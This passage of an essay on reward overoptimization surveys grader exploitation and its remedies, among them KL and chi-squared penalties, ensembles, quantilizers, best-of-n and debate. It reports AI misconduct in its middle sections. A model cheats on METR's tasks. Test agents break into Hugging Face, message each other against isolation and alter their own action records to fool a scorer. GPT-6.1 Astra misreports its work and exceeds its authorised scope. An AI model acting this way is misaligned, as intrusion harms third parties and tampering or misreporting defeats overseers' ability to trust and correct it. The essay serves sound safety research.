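|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | – |

The top of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. To see why the choice of how to count cheating matters so much, suppose a model tries a ten-hour task ten times, solving it three times, cheating four times and failing three times. Its success rate is 30% if cheats count as failures, 50% if they are discarded and 70% if they count as successes. The same ten attempts can therefore fall below, at or above the 50% success rate that defines the horizon. Discarding the cheats also left METR with no data on several of its most informative long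 tasks.

METR considers none of the three figures robust. The lowest is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. That figure could be too low, since the model might have been able to solve some of the tasks it cheated on honestly, or too high, since any cheating that METR missed still counts as success. METR relied instead on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend, and judged that the model's abilities are not significantly beyond the state of the art. It also thinks that prompts and the wording of tasks affect how often a model cheats.

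METR took some comfort from how openly the model misbehaved, because a developer that catches this would probably catch something worse. But METR would worry more about a later model that misbehaved much less, since that model might have learned to evade detection. Ngo and colleagues had made a similar argument about penalising only the cheating that supervisors notice. The test shows how the finished model behaved, but not which rewards produced the behaviour.

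### The July 2026 attack

An incident in July 2026 provides much more evidence about motive. Agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether an agent can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is based on six days that two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent at OpenAI. One of the three, Ajeya Cotra, had written in 2021 about models that aim for a judge's approval.

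They examined more than 70,000 messages and files agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them communicated, and about 700 took part in the attack.

The investigators concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked, and that stealing answers was a lesser motive. Many of the agents had impossible tasks. They had found the expected answer early, but in their reasoning they assumed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. Records of other test runs at Hugging Face might show how to pass that check. The agents spent days trying to pass it, although OpenAI's version of the test did not include one.

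OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes the agents as trying to find or steal solutions. METR's account seems better because it explains why agents kept going when they already had the expected answer and often thought an honest solution was impossible. But the investigators relied heavily on AI models to read the material, which they describe as often unreliable, and they couldn't run the main model involved.

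At least 20% of the agents in METR's dataset showed clear interest in altering the record of their own actions. In the cases METR saw, they wrote about fooling the automated scorer but never about fooling people. METR found small alterations in about 7% of the transcripts. This appears to conflict with OpenAI's statement that no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publishing.

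This was adversarial Goodhart by Gao and colleagues' definition, or at least a sustained attempt at it, since the agents never found a general way past the scorer in the days METR studied. Manheim and Garrabrant's definition also requires a second party with a different goal. The agents' reasoning mostly fits that description, but some agents ran experiments likely to fail their own task in order to gather information for the others, which a simple maximiser of its own score would not do.

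So the capability that Gao and colleagues expected now exists. But the attack took place during a test, and METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

### What training had rewarded

OpenAI reviewed the training runs behind the models and found cases where agents were rewarded for getting around a task's limits. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing it, only by trying inputs and observing the outputs. The agent gained access to the original and copied it. It received a positive reward, and training reinforced the behaviour. In another task, the instructions required a setting that the agent's interface didn't offer. The agent took control of more of the machine than OpenAI had intended, changed the setting and also earned a reward.

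OpenAI reports that cheating rose over the training runs that contributed to the incident. In one run, agents also probed systems outside their permitted limits more often as training went on. Unauthorised messages between agents stayed about as common overall, but more serious ones, such as those sharing data OpenAI had not meant agents to share, rose sharply. This is the best evidence that training rewarded the behaviour, because it includes both individual cases that were rewarded and a rise during training.

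This evidence has limits. OpenAI reviewed the models' written reasoning after the event, when it knew what to look for, and outsiders can't repeat the review. It is also unclear how much of the behaviour should count as cheating, because most of it was finding answers on public websites or in a project's version history, and OpenAI notes that it sometimes wants an agent to find shortcuts. The behaviour also depends strongly on the setting. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI's production software and instructions reduced attempts to compromise outside systems more than a hundredfold.

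Impossible tasks seem to have mattered a good deal. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no model has solved, yet those 198 account for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. Agents were also more likely to join the discussion when OpenAI let them reason for longer. ExploitGym was a test, but OpenAI admits it can't ensure that every training task is solvable as intended either, and a model can earn the reward on an unsolvable task only by cheating.

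We can't tell from a rewarded cheat alone whether a model has learned one trick or a wider habit of following the grader. The wider habit is hard to detect because a model that pursues the grader's approval behaves identically to one that pursues the intended goal whenever the grader rewards the right thing. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) compare this to an earlier agent that learned to run right instead of seeking a coin, because the coin had always been at the right-hand end of the game level.

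To separate the two, the researchers trained models on invented documents saying that the grader rewards something other than what users or developers want, then counted how often the models followed each. The models were checkpoints, or copies saved during training, from a run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capability and included no safety training. According to the abstract in Apollo Research's *All Science Papers*, these checkpoints often did what the grader rewarded on coding and alignment tasks, and did so more as training went on. This is evidence of the wider habit, at least in one run. Safety training might weaken it before a model reaches users.

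In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues published Anthropic's study of how reward hacking in its production training affects behaviour outside the graded tasks. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* cites it as evidence that hacking learned in training can generalise to broader misalignment, and cites a 2024 study by Denison and colleagues as evidence that hacking can spread to tampering with the reward itself. Like OpenAI's review, this is evidence about the effects of training. If the finding holds widely, a loophole in a coding test can affect a model's behaviour outside coding, but evidence that this can happen doesn't show how often developers should expect it.

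### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reports that the model behaved more deceptively in internal tests than its predecessor. It sometimes misreported what it had done, and it went beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and on how it described its work to users.

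The model had also improved at finishing difficult tasks instead of giving up. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that Jain said it is hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles. A reward for finished work could have produced both changes, because it reinforces persistence whether or not the user authorised each step, but this is a guess. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI planned to look for the root cause, keep the same base model and use further reinforcement learning to reward the right behaviour.

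The case therefore shows only behaviour, and none of these accounts mentions an exploited grader. It also counts against the idea that each more capable model behaves worse. OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra stayed within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and attributed this partly to changes in grading during reinforcement learning.

### Is there a curve for this regime?

Gao and colleagues' other warning, that their curves might break down, is harder to check. Testing it would require the proxy score and, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) specifies, independently assessed performance at successive steps of training. OpenAI's plots show how often agents misbehaved, and the o3 result shows whose preference a model followed. Both measures rise during training, but neither is the true score.

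The true score might not follow the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured. In the invented solvable task, cheating rises from 1% to 9% while correct answers rise from 10% to 91%, so a plot of correctness would look like a success. On the impossible task, the true score falls from the start if a cheat is worse than an honest failure, as it plainly is when it involves breaking into another company.

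The newest scaling law doesn't cover this setting either. Aouad and colleagues expect long-running agents to make overoptimization worse, but in their September 2026 experiments they used learned reward models to score written answers.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) comes closer, because its design could trace such a curve for model graders. One model grades answers against a rubric during training. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then regrades the same answers against the same rubric, and counts a criterion as met only if all three agree. The panel serves as the equivalent of Gao and colleagues' gold model, so a growing gap between the two scores would mean the policy is exploiting the training grader. The panel's members matched human graders on medical and scientific answers about as well as people match one another, scoring roughly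 80 on a measure where 100 is perfect.

Both graders use the same rubric, so the gap can't show anything the rubric leaves out. The comparison would be even harder with agents, because an independent judge has to rely on records of what the agent did, and some of the agents in July were trying to alter their records.

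## Remedies, and where they came from

Reward-model error and rater error need different remedies, because raters can catch the first but not the second. Most remedies in regular use deal with reward-model error, either by limiting how far optimisation goes or by making the score harder to exploit.

### Penalising drift

The KL penalty came to language models from work on music generation. In *Sequence Tutor* (2017), Natasha Jaques and colleagues trained a network that could already write melodies to follow the rules of music theory as well. Rewarding it only for following the rules could have made it forget what it had learned from real tunes, so they also penalised it for departing from the original network's probabilities. They took the idea from control theory, where researchers had studied controllers that are penalised for pushing a system away from its natural motion. Ziegler and colleagues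 followed Jaques's team when they applied the penalty to feedback training in 2019.

In the gold-model experiments, the KL penalty acted like early stopping. PPO itself also restrains the policy by discouraging large steps away from the policy's recent versions. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* reports that this built-in restraint seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty, though the researchers did not know why. Lambert writes in his RLHF Book that a stronger penalty reduces overoptimization even at the same KL divergence, but Gao and colleagues measured no such benefit.

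KL divergence also barely registers rare but extreme changes, which is how heavy-tailed errors can defeat the penalty. Making a one-in-a-billion answer appear once in a thousand times costs only 0.013 nats. The chi-squared divergence,

$$\chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\right)^2\right]-1,$$

squares the ratio instead of taking its logarithm, and comes to about 1,000 for the same change.

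Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues argued in *Correlated Proxies* (2025) that developers should penalise this quantity. Rescale the true score $T$ and the proxy score $P$ so that each averages zero over the starting policy's answers, with a standard deviation of one, and let $\rho>0$ be their correlation. Then $P=\rho T+\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,W$, where $W$ is the part of the proxy unrelated to the true score. A standard inequality (Cauchy–Schwarz) says that no policy can raise the average of $W$ above $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, so

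$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[T]\;\ge\;\frac{1}{\rho}\left(\mathbb{E}_\pi[P]-\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

With a correlation of 0.9, a proxy gain of 0.8 at $\chi^2=1$ guarantees a true gain of at least 0.4. At $\chi^2=10$, the true score may have fallen despite the same proxy gain.

Laidlaw and colleagues found that, in four settings including feedback training, their penalty reduced reward hacking more than the usual one. But the guarantee requires knowing the correlation, and measuring it takes true scores for a sample of ordinary answers. If raters supply those scores, the guarantee covers only what raters approve of.

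### Fresh labels in repeated rounds

A developer can also let the policy change, then ask raters to judge its new answers and refit the reward model. Christiano and colleagues found in 2017 that they needed to do this. When they collected all the comparisons in advance, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it played endless rallies. Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic later updated their reward models and policies about once a week with new human judgments, and reported that this improved both the data and the models.

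Fresh labels and the KL penalty work together. A commenter on *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference* values the penalty mainly because it slows changes in the policy enough for the reward model to keep up.

Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their formula for reinforcement learning, $R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence. Suppose training covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, each with a new reward model. If every round starts again at the steep beginning of the curve, the total gain is

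$$k\cdot\frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha-\beta\log\frac{d}{k}\right)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)+\beta\,d\log k.$$

The extra rounds add the last term, $\beta d\log k$. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.4$, a single round peaks at a gold score of 1.79, about 20 nats from the start. Covering the same distance in two rounds would give 3.04, and in four rounds 4.28. Each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount to the score but roughly doubles the cost of labels.

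These figures are probably too good. The derivation assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same across rounds and that the distances add up, and Gao and colleagues tested neither assumption. It also implies that enough rounds would produce an unlimited gain, because each round repeats the formula's unrealistically steep start. The researchers expected the result to hold only up to some maximum $k$. Even if the formula holds, fresh labels repair only the part of the loss that $\beta$ describes. The steady gap between proxy and gold scores, which Gao and colleagues attribute to regressional Goodhart, remains.

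New labels also don't help if the raters' judgment is the problem. Williams and colleagues collected new simulated reactions after every update, and their chatbots became more harmful with each round.

### Ensembles and pessimism

Reward models trained on the same comparisons from different random starting points tend to give similar scores to ordinary answers but different scores to strange ones. Suppose five of them score one answer between 2.8 and 3.1, and score another at 9, 2, 1.5, 1.5 and 1. The averages are almost equal, but the lowest scores are 2.8 and 1, so a developer who goes by the lowest score picks the first answer. Christiano and colleagues already used several reward models in 2017, partly to find pairs of answers on which the models' predictions differed and send those to a human.

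Thomas Coste and colleagues (2023) repeated the gold-model experiment with ensembles of reward models, either taking the lowest score or subtracting a penalty for disagreement among the models. With best-of-n, this practically eliminated overoptimization and improved performance by up to 70%. Ensembles still helped when the researchers made a quarter of the labels wrong. With PPO, ensembles reduced overoptimization, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it.

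Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues were less optimistic about ensembles the same year. They found that ensembles worked better if their members differed from pretraining onwards, not just in fine-tuning, but the members still shared some mistakes, which the policies learned to exploit. If all five models overrate an answer by the same amount, there is no disagreement to penalise. Coste's gold model might also have missed mistakes it shared with the ensemble, so I would trust Eisenstein's more cautious result.

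Ensembles are one form of pessimism, which means trusting a score less where the reward model has little evidence for it. The idea comes from statistics and reinforcement-learning theory. According to Aouad and colleagues, a 2023 result by Zhu and colleagues shows that a policy trained on the best-fitting reward model can fail where a pessimistic one succeeds, provided the comparisons cover the relevant answers.

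Audrey Huang and colleagues (2025) applied pessimism to best-of-n. They proved that ordinary best-of-n can get worse as $n$ grows, and replaced it with a sampling rule based on the chi-squared penalty. Their rule weights an answer in proportion to how far its score exceeds a threshold, so an answer that clears the threshold by 8 points gets eight times the weight of one that clears it by 1. Under a KL penalty, the weight would grow exponentially with the score. With a suitable chi-squared penalty, drawing more answers does not make the results worse, but choosing that penalty still requires some idea of how wrong the reward model is.

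### Taylor's quantilizer

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, developed a remedy from agent theory. In the field's standard model, an ideal agent maximises expected utility, and she asked how to make such an agent safer when its utility function leaves something out. MIRI illustrated the problem in 2015 with an agent whose goal is to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash.

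A quantilizer starts from a distribution of actions its designers trust, such as the actions people would take, weighted by how likely people are to take them. It ranks these actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction $q$ and picks one of those at random according to the original weights. With $q=1$ it imitates people, and as $q$ approaches zero it becomes a maximiser.

Let $\gamma(a)$ be the trusted probability of an action $a$. The top fraction has a total probability of $q$, so scaling it up to one multiplies each probability by at most $1/q$. For any cost $c(a)$ that is never negative, the quantilizer's average cost is therefore

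$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a)\;\le\;\frac{1}{q}\sum_a \gamma(a)\,c(a).$$

If people doing the task cause £2 of unmeasured harm on average, a quantilizer with $q=0.1$ causes at most £20 on average, and one with $q=0.01$ at most £200. These limits hold even if the designers don't know what the harm is or which actions cause it.

Taylor also proved that no other strategy offers a better guarantee. Suppose people take an action once in a million times, and an agent takes it half the time. If that action costs £2 million and all others are free, the average cost is £2 for people and £1 million for the agent. The worst case depends only on the largest factor by which a strategy multiplies any action's probability. If that factor is limited to $1/q$, a quantilizer gets the highest expected utility, because it gives the best-ranked actions as much probability as the limit allows until the probability runs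 out. In *Another view of quantilizers*, from January 2016, Taylor presented this as an answer to Goodhart's law, for a measure that is accurate on average over ordinary actions but may be wildly wrong about a rare one.

The guarantee depends on the quality of the trusted distribution, and it weakens when an agent makes many decisions. An agent that quantilizes ten successive steps with $q=0.1$ can make a particular sequence of steps $10^{10}$ times as likely as it is under the trusted distribution. MIRI noted that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games.

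The guarantee also assumes that what the utility function omits can do harm but not much good. Ryan Carey argued in *When to use quantilization* (2019) that if hidden losses have a limit but hidden benefits don't, either plain imitation or plain maximisation offers a better guarantee than quantilization. If neither has a limit, only imitation offers any guarantee, because a quantilizer might discard a rare action that does enormous good.

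Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with human demonstrations. In one, a hopping robot was supposed to move forward, but the measured reward was how far it leaned. An agent trained to maximise that reward leaned over and fell. Quantilizers did better than maximisers on all three tasks. But they clearly beat plain imitation only on the hopping task, with $q=0.01$, and did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two, including a pinball game, the only task where the theory gave a guarantee.

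### Best-of-n has the same bound

Best-of-n can return an answer only if it is among the $n$ draws. If a single draw produces that answer with probability $p$, the probability that it appears among $n$ draws is at most $np$. Best-of-n therefore makes no answer more than $n$ times as likely as a single draw does, and the average of any non-negative measure of harm rises at most $n$-fold. This is the quantilizer's guarantee with $q=1/n$, and it holds however badly the reward model ranks the answers.

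At the same bound, a quantilizer gets a higher average score and moves further in KL divergence. The table gives scores in standard deviations, assuming they follow a bell curve.

| Method | Largest increase in any answer's probability | Average proxy score | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 10 | 10-fold | 1.54 | 1.4 |
| Quantilizer, $q=0.1$ | 10-fold | 1.75 | 2.3 |
| Best of 100 | 100-fold | 2.51 | 3.6 |
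| Quantilizer, $q=0.01$ | 100-fold | 2.67 | 4.6 |

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has no such limit, since it can multiply an answer's probability by any amount if the score is high enough. Yet the two methods are close relatives. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, showed that best-of-n gives essentially the policy that feedback training would learn from a transformed reward. Let $u$ again be the share of the starting policy's answers that score below a given answer. Best-of-n multiplies that answer's probability by

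$$n\,u^{\,n-1}=n\,e^{(n-1)\log u},$$

which is the ideal policy under a KL penalty of strength $1/(n-1)$ when the reward is $\log u$. This reward depends only on rank and can't exceed zero. A string of nonsense with an absurdly high score gains no more than any other answer that comes top.

The bound is weak when $n$ is large. If one ordinary answer in a hundred is bad but gets a top score, the bound allows 4% bad answers at $n=4$, which is almost exactly the true rate, but 100% at $n=100$. A developer who has true scores for a sample of answers can instead estimate average quality for each $n$. *Whether or Where?* (2026) uses the same weights to write the average quality of best-of-n as a weighted average of true quality at each rank. Suppose quality rises evenly from 0 to almost 1 with rank, except that the top 1% of answers are worthless. Average quality is then 0.49 for a single draw,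 0.81 for the best of 10 and 0.36 for the best of 100, so the developer should stop at about ten.

The bound also covers flaws that raters overlook, because it doesn't depend on what the score measures. If the starting policy gives a convincing wrong answer once in a thousand times, the best of 16 does so at most 16 times in a thousand, even if every judge prefers those answers. But the bound is useful only if the starting policy rarely fails. If it already agrees with false claims 30% of the time, the best of four could agree every time without exceeding the bound. Many developers also now draw their samples from models already trained with reinforcement learning, in which case the bound limits only what the final selection adds.

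### Did practitioners take best-of-n from quantilizers?

The citations suggest that best-of-n did not come from Taylor's paper. Gao and colleagues list that paper among general approaches to reducing overoptimization, so at least some people at OpenAI knew of it by 2022. But when they describe best-of-n, they cite Stiennon and colleagues for the KL formula and a 2021 OpenAI paper on web browsing for the method of estimating scores. They also call it rejection sampling or reranking. Researchers in speech recognition and machine translation were reranking lists of candidate outputs long before anyone applied the technique to chatbots.

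The idea is also simple enough that people have found it more than once. Carey points out that Mishra and colleagues independently rediscovered quantilization in 2017 for robots that plan with a learned model of the world. Carey thought quantilization was one of the best innovations in AI safety, but said in 2019 that the field had given it little attention.

People interested in quantilizers connected them to language models later. In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, from July 2022, Adam Jermyn proposed drawing many outputs from a language model and returning the best as a natural way to build a quantilizer. OpenAI had by then used this method, known as best-of-n, for at least two years. Jermyn saw limited value in it, because drawing a thousand answers gives only about ten bits of selection, and a larger model might be a better use of the computing power. He also worried that a model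 prompted to write as a good and capable person might sometimes imitate someone who only seems good, and that stronger selection would find such cases more often.

A commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers* calls best-of-n "almost as good" as a quantilizer, and considers Taylor's optimality theorem more important than the general advice to stay near a safe policy, which feedback training already followed. That seems a fair division of credit, since agent theory supplied a guarantee for a method that practitioners had adopted because it was easy and worked. *Quantilization*, a reference page on LessWrong, still describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

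### Helping the raters

In 2026 developers can manage reward-model error reasonably well for written answers, as long as they keep paying people to check the policy's output. Lambert considers overoptimization unavoidable with a learned reward. Fresh human judgments do reveal it, and developers need some of them to know when to stop, whichever of the methods above they use. To reduce rater error, developers have to improve the judgments themselves, and Gao and colleagues name recursive reward modelling as one approach.

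Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind proposed recursive reward modelling in 2018. Developers first train assistants on tasks that people can judge, then use those assistants to help people judge harder tasks. A rater who can't assess a long program could ask one assistant to write tests and another to explain each part. In 2021, Jeff Wu and colleagues at OpenAI tried a related approach by training a model to summarise whole books. The model summarised short passages and then summarised those summaries, so raters never had to read the book. Its summaries were sensible, but they matched the quality of human-written ones for only about 5% of books.

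Model-written critiques are the simplest kind of help. William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) trained models to point out flaws in summaries, and raters with these critiques found about 50% more flaws. The researchers also found signs that the models could detect flaws that their critiques left out. In 2024 Nat McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, trained a critic for computer code that caught more bugs than paid human reviewers. It also reported bugs that didn't exist, but people working with it reported fewer of these than it did alone.

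In debate, two models argue against each other in front of a judge. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018, drawing on complexity theory, which studies how hard problems are to solve and check. They proved that if both debaters play perfectly, a judge who can verify only simple steps could in principle settle much harder questions. The proof came from computer science, not from MIRI's programme.

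Akbir Khan and colleagues tested debate in 2024 on QuALITY, the reading dataset that Wen and colleagues used. Human judges who couldn't see the passage answered 88% of questions correctly after a debate, compared with 60% without help. The debaters could quote the passage, and a program marked which quotations were genuine. Judges became more accurate when the researchers optimised the debaters for persuasiveness, whereas training models to persuade had misled Wen's raters. Invented evidence is much less useful to a debater when the opponent can read the text and quotations are checked.

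That advantage may not carry over to other tasks. Hearing two arguments about a proof, for example, helps little if the judge can't follow them. Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) used weaker language models as judges. The judges did better with debate than alone when the debaters had a text that the judges lacked, but results were mixed when everyone had the same information.

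Recursive reward modelling has a deeper limit, which Christiano, Cotra and Mark Xu described in 2021. Suppose an assistant has to report whether a diamond is still in a vault, and someone has tampered with the camera. If human raters can't tell the two kinds of report apart, training on their judgments rewards the assistant as much for reporting what they would believe from the picture as for reporting what it has learned about the diamond. An assistant trained this way could repeat the raters' mistake with more authority.

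A remedy for rater error has to produce a model that misleads people less, but the experiments with critiques and debate measured only whether people judged better. They did not train a new model on the improved judgments and test whether it misled people less. The agreement penalty for sycophancy is also limited, because it works only if someone knows which claims are false. Developers still rely heavily on tests after training, such as those that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra.

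## Did theory predict the failures, and was it needed?

Anyone could have correctly said that raters would sometimes reward bad answers, so a real prediction has to meet stricter criteria. It must have been made before anyone saw the outcome, and it must be specific enough to rule out other plausible results. It must also give the right mechanism, because a forecast can come true by luck, and some experiment must have been able to prove it wrong.

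The best-of-n formula in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* passes most of these tests, although it has no theoretical basis. It correctly predicted gold scores far beyond the data the researchers used to choose it, and the prediction could easily have failed. However, the formula doesn't explain why the scores follow that pattern. Most of the earlier warnings described a mechanism, but none made a numerical prediction.

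The table applies the tests to four outcomes. The years in the first column show when each outcome was first clearly measured in a language model.

| Outcome | Closest earlier warning | Made in time? | Specific? | Right mechanism? | Could it have failed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True score rises, then falls (2020) | Manheim and Garrabrant's extremal Goodhart, 2018 | Yes | Shape only | Probably | Partly |
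| Sycophancy (2022) | Cotra's approval-seeking models, 2021 | Yes | Direction only | Partly | Yes |
| Misled evaluators (2024) | Demski and Garrabrant on judges, 2019 | Yes, but after the robot hand | Direction only | Disputed | Yes, but nobody has run a fair test |
| Exploited graders (by 2024) | Manheim and Garrabrant's adversarial Goodhart, 2018 | Yes, but after the video games | No | Partly | Hardly |

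Extremal Goodhart described the right shape of curve two years before Stiennon and colleagues measured it. But the full taxonomy also allows for a true score that keeps rising and one that stays flat, so almost any curve would have fitted one of the variants. Demski and Garrabrant made a riskier prediction by giving the order in which the variants should appear as optimisation increases. The evidence so far roughly fits that order. Modest optimisation raises the true score by less than the proxy score suggests, harder optimisation lowers the true score, and deliberate attempts to game the grader have come from much more capable models. But the measured curves bend more gently than Demski and Garrabrant feared.

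Cotra's prediction seemed to fail at first, because feedback training barely changed the rates of agreement that Perez and colleagues measured. Later research partly supported it by showing that optimisation can amplify raters' preference for agreement. But feedback training is only one cause of sycophancy, and the others don't involve a judge's approval.

The warning that models would mislead their judges has the least satisfactory test. Wen and colleagues' raters approved more wrong answers after the model was trained, as Demski and Garrabrant would have expected, but the reward model had never received the passages the questions were about. Nobody said how capable a model would need to be to exploit its grader, so a few years without such failures would not have counted against the prediction.

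Choosing the closest warning after the event also makes the forecasters look more accurate than they were, just as the best of a hundred noisy estimates looks better than it is. Some expectations failed. For example, Gao's team thought that larger policies might overoptimize much sooner, but the larger of the two they compared did not. Still, luck would not usually produce four warnings that were all right about the direction. Only the adversarial warning depends on an agent with goals, so informal argument and statistics deserve most of the credit for prediction.

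### Did theory lead people to look?

A theory that predicts nothing can still matter if it leads researchers to look for a failure, explains what they find or provides a remedy. Agent theory and informal arguments about AI risk differ in how well they have done each of these.

Christiano and colleagues began their 2017 paper with the practical problem that nobody knows how to write a reward function for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. They connected this to worries about AI systems whose objectives differ from ours, citing the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They hoped their method would let powerful systems serve "complex human values rather than low-complexity goals". When an agent learned to play endless rallies at Pong, they cited *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* again. Informal argument helped motivate both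 the method and the search for its faults.

Agent theory had a smaller part. In the same paper, Christiano and colleagues note that their method could be seen as an instance of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a 2016 theory of idealised agents in which a human and a robot play a game whose aim is to maximise the human's reward. But they wrote that their algorithm followed the basic approach of Riad Akrour and colleagues, who had trained much simpler systems on human preferences in 2012 and 2014. Leike's proposal for recursive reward modelling, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), cites "Learning What to Value", Daniel Dewey's theory of agents that are uncertain about their own goals. These citations show that the researchers knew the theory, but not that they needed it.

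In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues said they wanted to improve language models, because imitating human text doesn't correct the mistakes a model makes in its own writing, and formulas such as ROUGE are poor substitutes for human judgment. They also wanted to move towards debate and recursive reward modelling, which require people and models to communicate in ordinary language.

The researchers also warned about rater error, calling it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same raters who had trained it, because training rewards the model for exploiting quirks in their judgments. Raters preferred the copying summariser to human-written summaries on 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles, which the researchers found worrying. The raters had some reason to favour copying, since the researchers judged 26 of 30 copied Reddit summaries accurate, compared with 8 of 30 from a model trained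 to imitate human summaries. But that doesn't explain why raters also preferred copying to the human-written summaries.

In a comment on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, his later defence of the work, Christiano thinks someone else would probably have developed feedback training. He thinks John Schulman's team built ChatGPT, and that Schulman, a specialist in reinforcement learning, would have tried this method or something equally good. Another commenter replies that Schulman was himself motivated by safety, so his case doesn't show that the method would have been developed without safety concerns.

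Ziegler and colleagues provide better evidence for Christiano's view in their paper. They report that during the same period Florian Böhm and colleagues were fitting a reward function to human evaluations of summaries and training a model against it. The title of that work, "Better rewards yield better summaries", suggests an ordinary engineering aim. Researchers would probably have noticed overoptimization soon afterwards, since Paulus, Xiong and Socher had already found that ROUGE scores could rise while readability fell.

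Any competent team will find reward-model error, because it eventually produces text that nobody likes. Rater error is usually harder to notice because raters like the resulting text, so someone has to suspect it before spending money on better judges. Informal argument was more useful here, although the robot hand and the GPT-4o update show that some cases are obvious to people outside the rating process.

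Gao and colleagues hoped that measuring overoptimization would help theorists model Goodhart's law in neural networks, which they thought could be critical for avoiding dangerous misalignment. As reasons to expect misalignment, they cite a 2015 paper led by MIRI's Nate Soares and Steve Omohundro's 2008 argument that agents with very different goals would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources. They end by hoping for more work connecting conceptual and empirical research. Agent theory therefore helped motivate the experiment, but it didn't determine the design or the formulas.

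### A route through overfitting

In November 2022 the machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein reached much the same idea from overfitting. A developer who wants a classifier to label new images correctly can't train on those images or optimise accuracy directly, so the developer optimises a related objective on other images. At first, both the objective and accuracy on new images improve. Then accuracy stops improving, and with further training it often gets worse. Sohl-Dickstein called this last stage the strong version of Goodhart's law and applied it to schools, elections and economies.

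A small example shows how the decline can happen. Suppose the true value of $y$ is always zero, but three measurements at $x=0$, $1$ and $2$ give $0.1$, $-0.1$ and $0.1$. The best constant fit is $y=0.033$, which misses the measurements by about 0.09 on average. The curve

$$y=0.1-0.4x+0.2x^2$$

passes through all three points exactly. At $x=5$, however, the constant is still wrong by only 0.033, while the curve is wrong by 3.1. A perfect score on the measurements has made the prediction almost a hundred times worse.

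Sohl-Dickstein also noticed that the optimizer's curse explains why the option that looks best turns out worse than expected, but not why results on the real goal get worse in absolute terms. Gao and colleagues reached the same conclusion with their proof about noise and, like Sohl-Dickstein, describe overfitting as a special case of Goodhart's law. Sohl-Dickstein took his remedies from ordinary machine learning. They include penalising unusual behaviour, stopping early and using much larger models, all of which have counterparts in feedback training.

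His essay appeared after the curves, so it did not predict them. He learned of the term "overoptimization" when Leo Gao pointed him to a recent paper that used it. He was not an outsider to AI risk, since he said that the strong version of the law underlay most of his fears about AI. But his argument doesn't mention an idealised agent, so a researcher with standard training in machine learning could have anticipated reward-model error.

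Overfitting is a less useful comparison for rater error, because collecting more data of the same kind usually reduces overfitting but doesn't correct a mistake that the raters share.

### Explaining and treating the failures

Gao and colleagues chose their formulas by experiment and applied the Goodhart taxonomy afterwards. The taxonomy provided names for the two constants but no way to calculate them. Gao and colleagues also found, unexpectedly, that larger policies overoptimized no more than smaller ones, and they suggested a statistical explanation. Feedback training can be viewed as Bayesian inference with the starting policy as the prior, so a larger policy might only be a better model of the human demonstrations. The best candidates for explaining the fall in true reward also come from statistics and economics.

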